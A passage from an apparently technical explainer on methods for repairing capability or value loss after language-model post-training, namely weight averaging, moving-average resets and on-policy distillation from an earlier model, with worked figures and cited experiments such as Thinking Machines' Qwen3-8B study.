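| 0 (pretrained) | 42.4% | 2.4 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 26.5 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 35.2 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 43.0 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8% | 53.3 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The equal blend answered more exam questions correctly than either parent and halved the assistant's calibration error. But it lost about half of the gain in instruction-following from post-training, and all of the gain on ToxiGen. A blend with 90% assistant weights kept 98% of the instruction-following gain but only 35% of the ToxiGen gain. A developer therefore can't assume that a blend with 90% of the new weights keeps 90% of each gain.

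The paper recommends an equal blend as a simple default for accuracy and calibration, and advises developers to test any blend for safety before using it. It also states that no blend is less safe than the pretrained model, but its figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support that, because every blend scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen.

Two successive policies are much closer together than a pretrained model and an assistant, so averaging them may do less damage. Values that both policies share should mostly survive, but only one policy has the new rule, so averaging weakens it directly. For a simple reward head on a frozen backbone, this effect can be calculated exactly. If the old head scores the rice reminder 1.2 points above the alternative and the new head scores it 1.2 points below, an equal average scores them the same. With 80% of the new weights, the gap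 is −0.72 and the reminder's chance of winning is 33%, compared with 23% under the new head alone.

### Resetting to a moving average

Instead of averaging once at the end, a developer can keep a running average during training and return the policy to it from time to time:

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \eta\,\bar{\theta} + (1-\eta)\,\theta$$

The running average lags the policy. Suppose one weight moves steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 steps, and η is 0.98. The average is then at about 5.7, so resetting the weight to the average undoes 43% of its movement. As training continues, the policy has to relearn the lost part of the new reward.

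A reset is a milder repair than a rollback, but it reverses useful changes along with harmful ones. If most of the change in a weight came from learning to leave out the rice reminder, the reset will bring back some of the old habit. Lin and colleagues also tested a moving-average method, which reduced the alignment tax but lowered the reward, as the other methods did. That makes it hard to recommend over a single average, which needs no further training.

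### Distilling from the earlier model

On-policy distillation uses the earlier model as a teacher. The updated policy, the student, writes an answer, and the teacher gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each token according to

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{old}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

If the student gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.04, the value is −2.30 and the word becomes less likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.8, the value is 0.69 and the word becomes more likely. On average, this is the KL penalty from policy training, with no reward term, applied to prompts chosen for the repair.

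The AI company Thinking Machines tried this repair in October 2025. Its *On-Policy Distillation* describes an assistant built from Qwen3-8B that had to learn the company's internal documents. Training on the documents damaged the assistant's ability to follow instructions. Mixing in chat answers written by the original Qwen3-8B helped, but no mixture preserved the original instruction-following score. With low-rank adapters, the assistant learned less from the documents and still forgot. The company then distilled from the original model on general chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

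| Model | Questions on internal documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IFEval, and the score on the documents also rose. However, the company reports distillation only for the mildly damaged model, so the result does not show whether the method could repair the 40-point loss from training on documents alone.

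In this experiment, Thinking Machines wanted to restore old behaviour while keeping new knowledge. A developer who has changed a reward has the opposite goal, which is to restore old knowledge while keeping new behaviour. But a student distilled from the earlier model copies its old values along with its old knowledge. If the old policy added the rice reminder 99% of the time, distillation on cooking prompts will push the new policy back towards that rate.

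The obvious precaution is to leave out every prompt that the new rule covers. A developer could also use two teachers, a frozen copy of the updated policy for cooking prompts and the earlier model for everything else. No experiment described here has tested that arrangement on a reversed preference. The new rule could still weaken, because a teacher that favours warnings about medicine may strengthen features that those warnings share with reminders.

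Erased facts are harder to restore this way. The teacher scores only what the student writes, so a student that never writes "four days" is not directly trained to write it. Thinking Machines notes that training on fixed examples can introduce words the student would not have produced, while this kind of distillation selects among words it might already produce. The method is therefore better suited to recovering knowledge the student still has but fails to use than knowledge it has lost.

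Several developers adopted on-policy distillation in 2026. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes it as the final stage of training, meant to recover skills that had weakened over successive rounds of reinforcement learning. The final checkpoint of each earlier stage serves as a teacher on prompts from that stage's training set. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage". In its account of this stage, the GLM-5 report gives no figures for how much skill the model recovered or how much later learning it lost.

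Other developers use the method to combine skills from several specialised teachers. The Hugging Face community article *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models trained this way. Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teachers. The teachers are usually the same size as the student, so the method does not require a larger model.

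The student may match its teacher only on material close to the distillation prompts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three mathematics specialists from Qwen3-8B and distilled each into a fresh copy of that model (*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*). The students reached 97.1% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests. On competition problems, the students scored 8.56 points below the original model, though the specialists scored 11.43 points below it.

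The researchers' grouping of the tests exaggerates this contrast. They counted a test as familiar only if all three specialists kept more than 97% of the original score, so on every unfamiliar test at least one specialist had lost at least 3% of that score. This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which the teacher was the larger Qwen3-32B. That model was generally better than the students on these tests, yet the students still ended 2.96 points below their own starting point on the competition problems.

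These experiments copied new skills into an old model, so they are indirect evidence about repair. They do suggest that a developer should include tests well outside the subjects of the distillation prompts in the retention set. Wang and colleagues also added replay that preserved the original model's behaviour during distillation. This improved scores on five of eight unfamiliar tests and slightly lowered scores on the familiar ones. In a value update, that replay would need the same filtering as the distillation prompts, because the original model's behaviour includes the preference the developer has removed.
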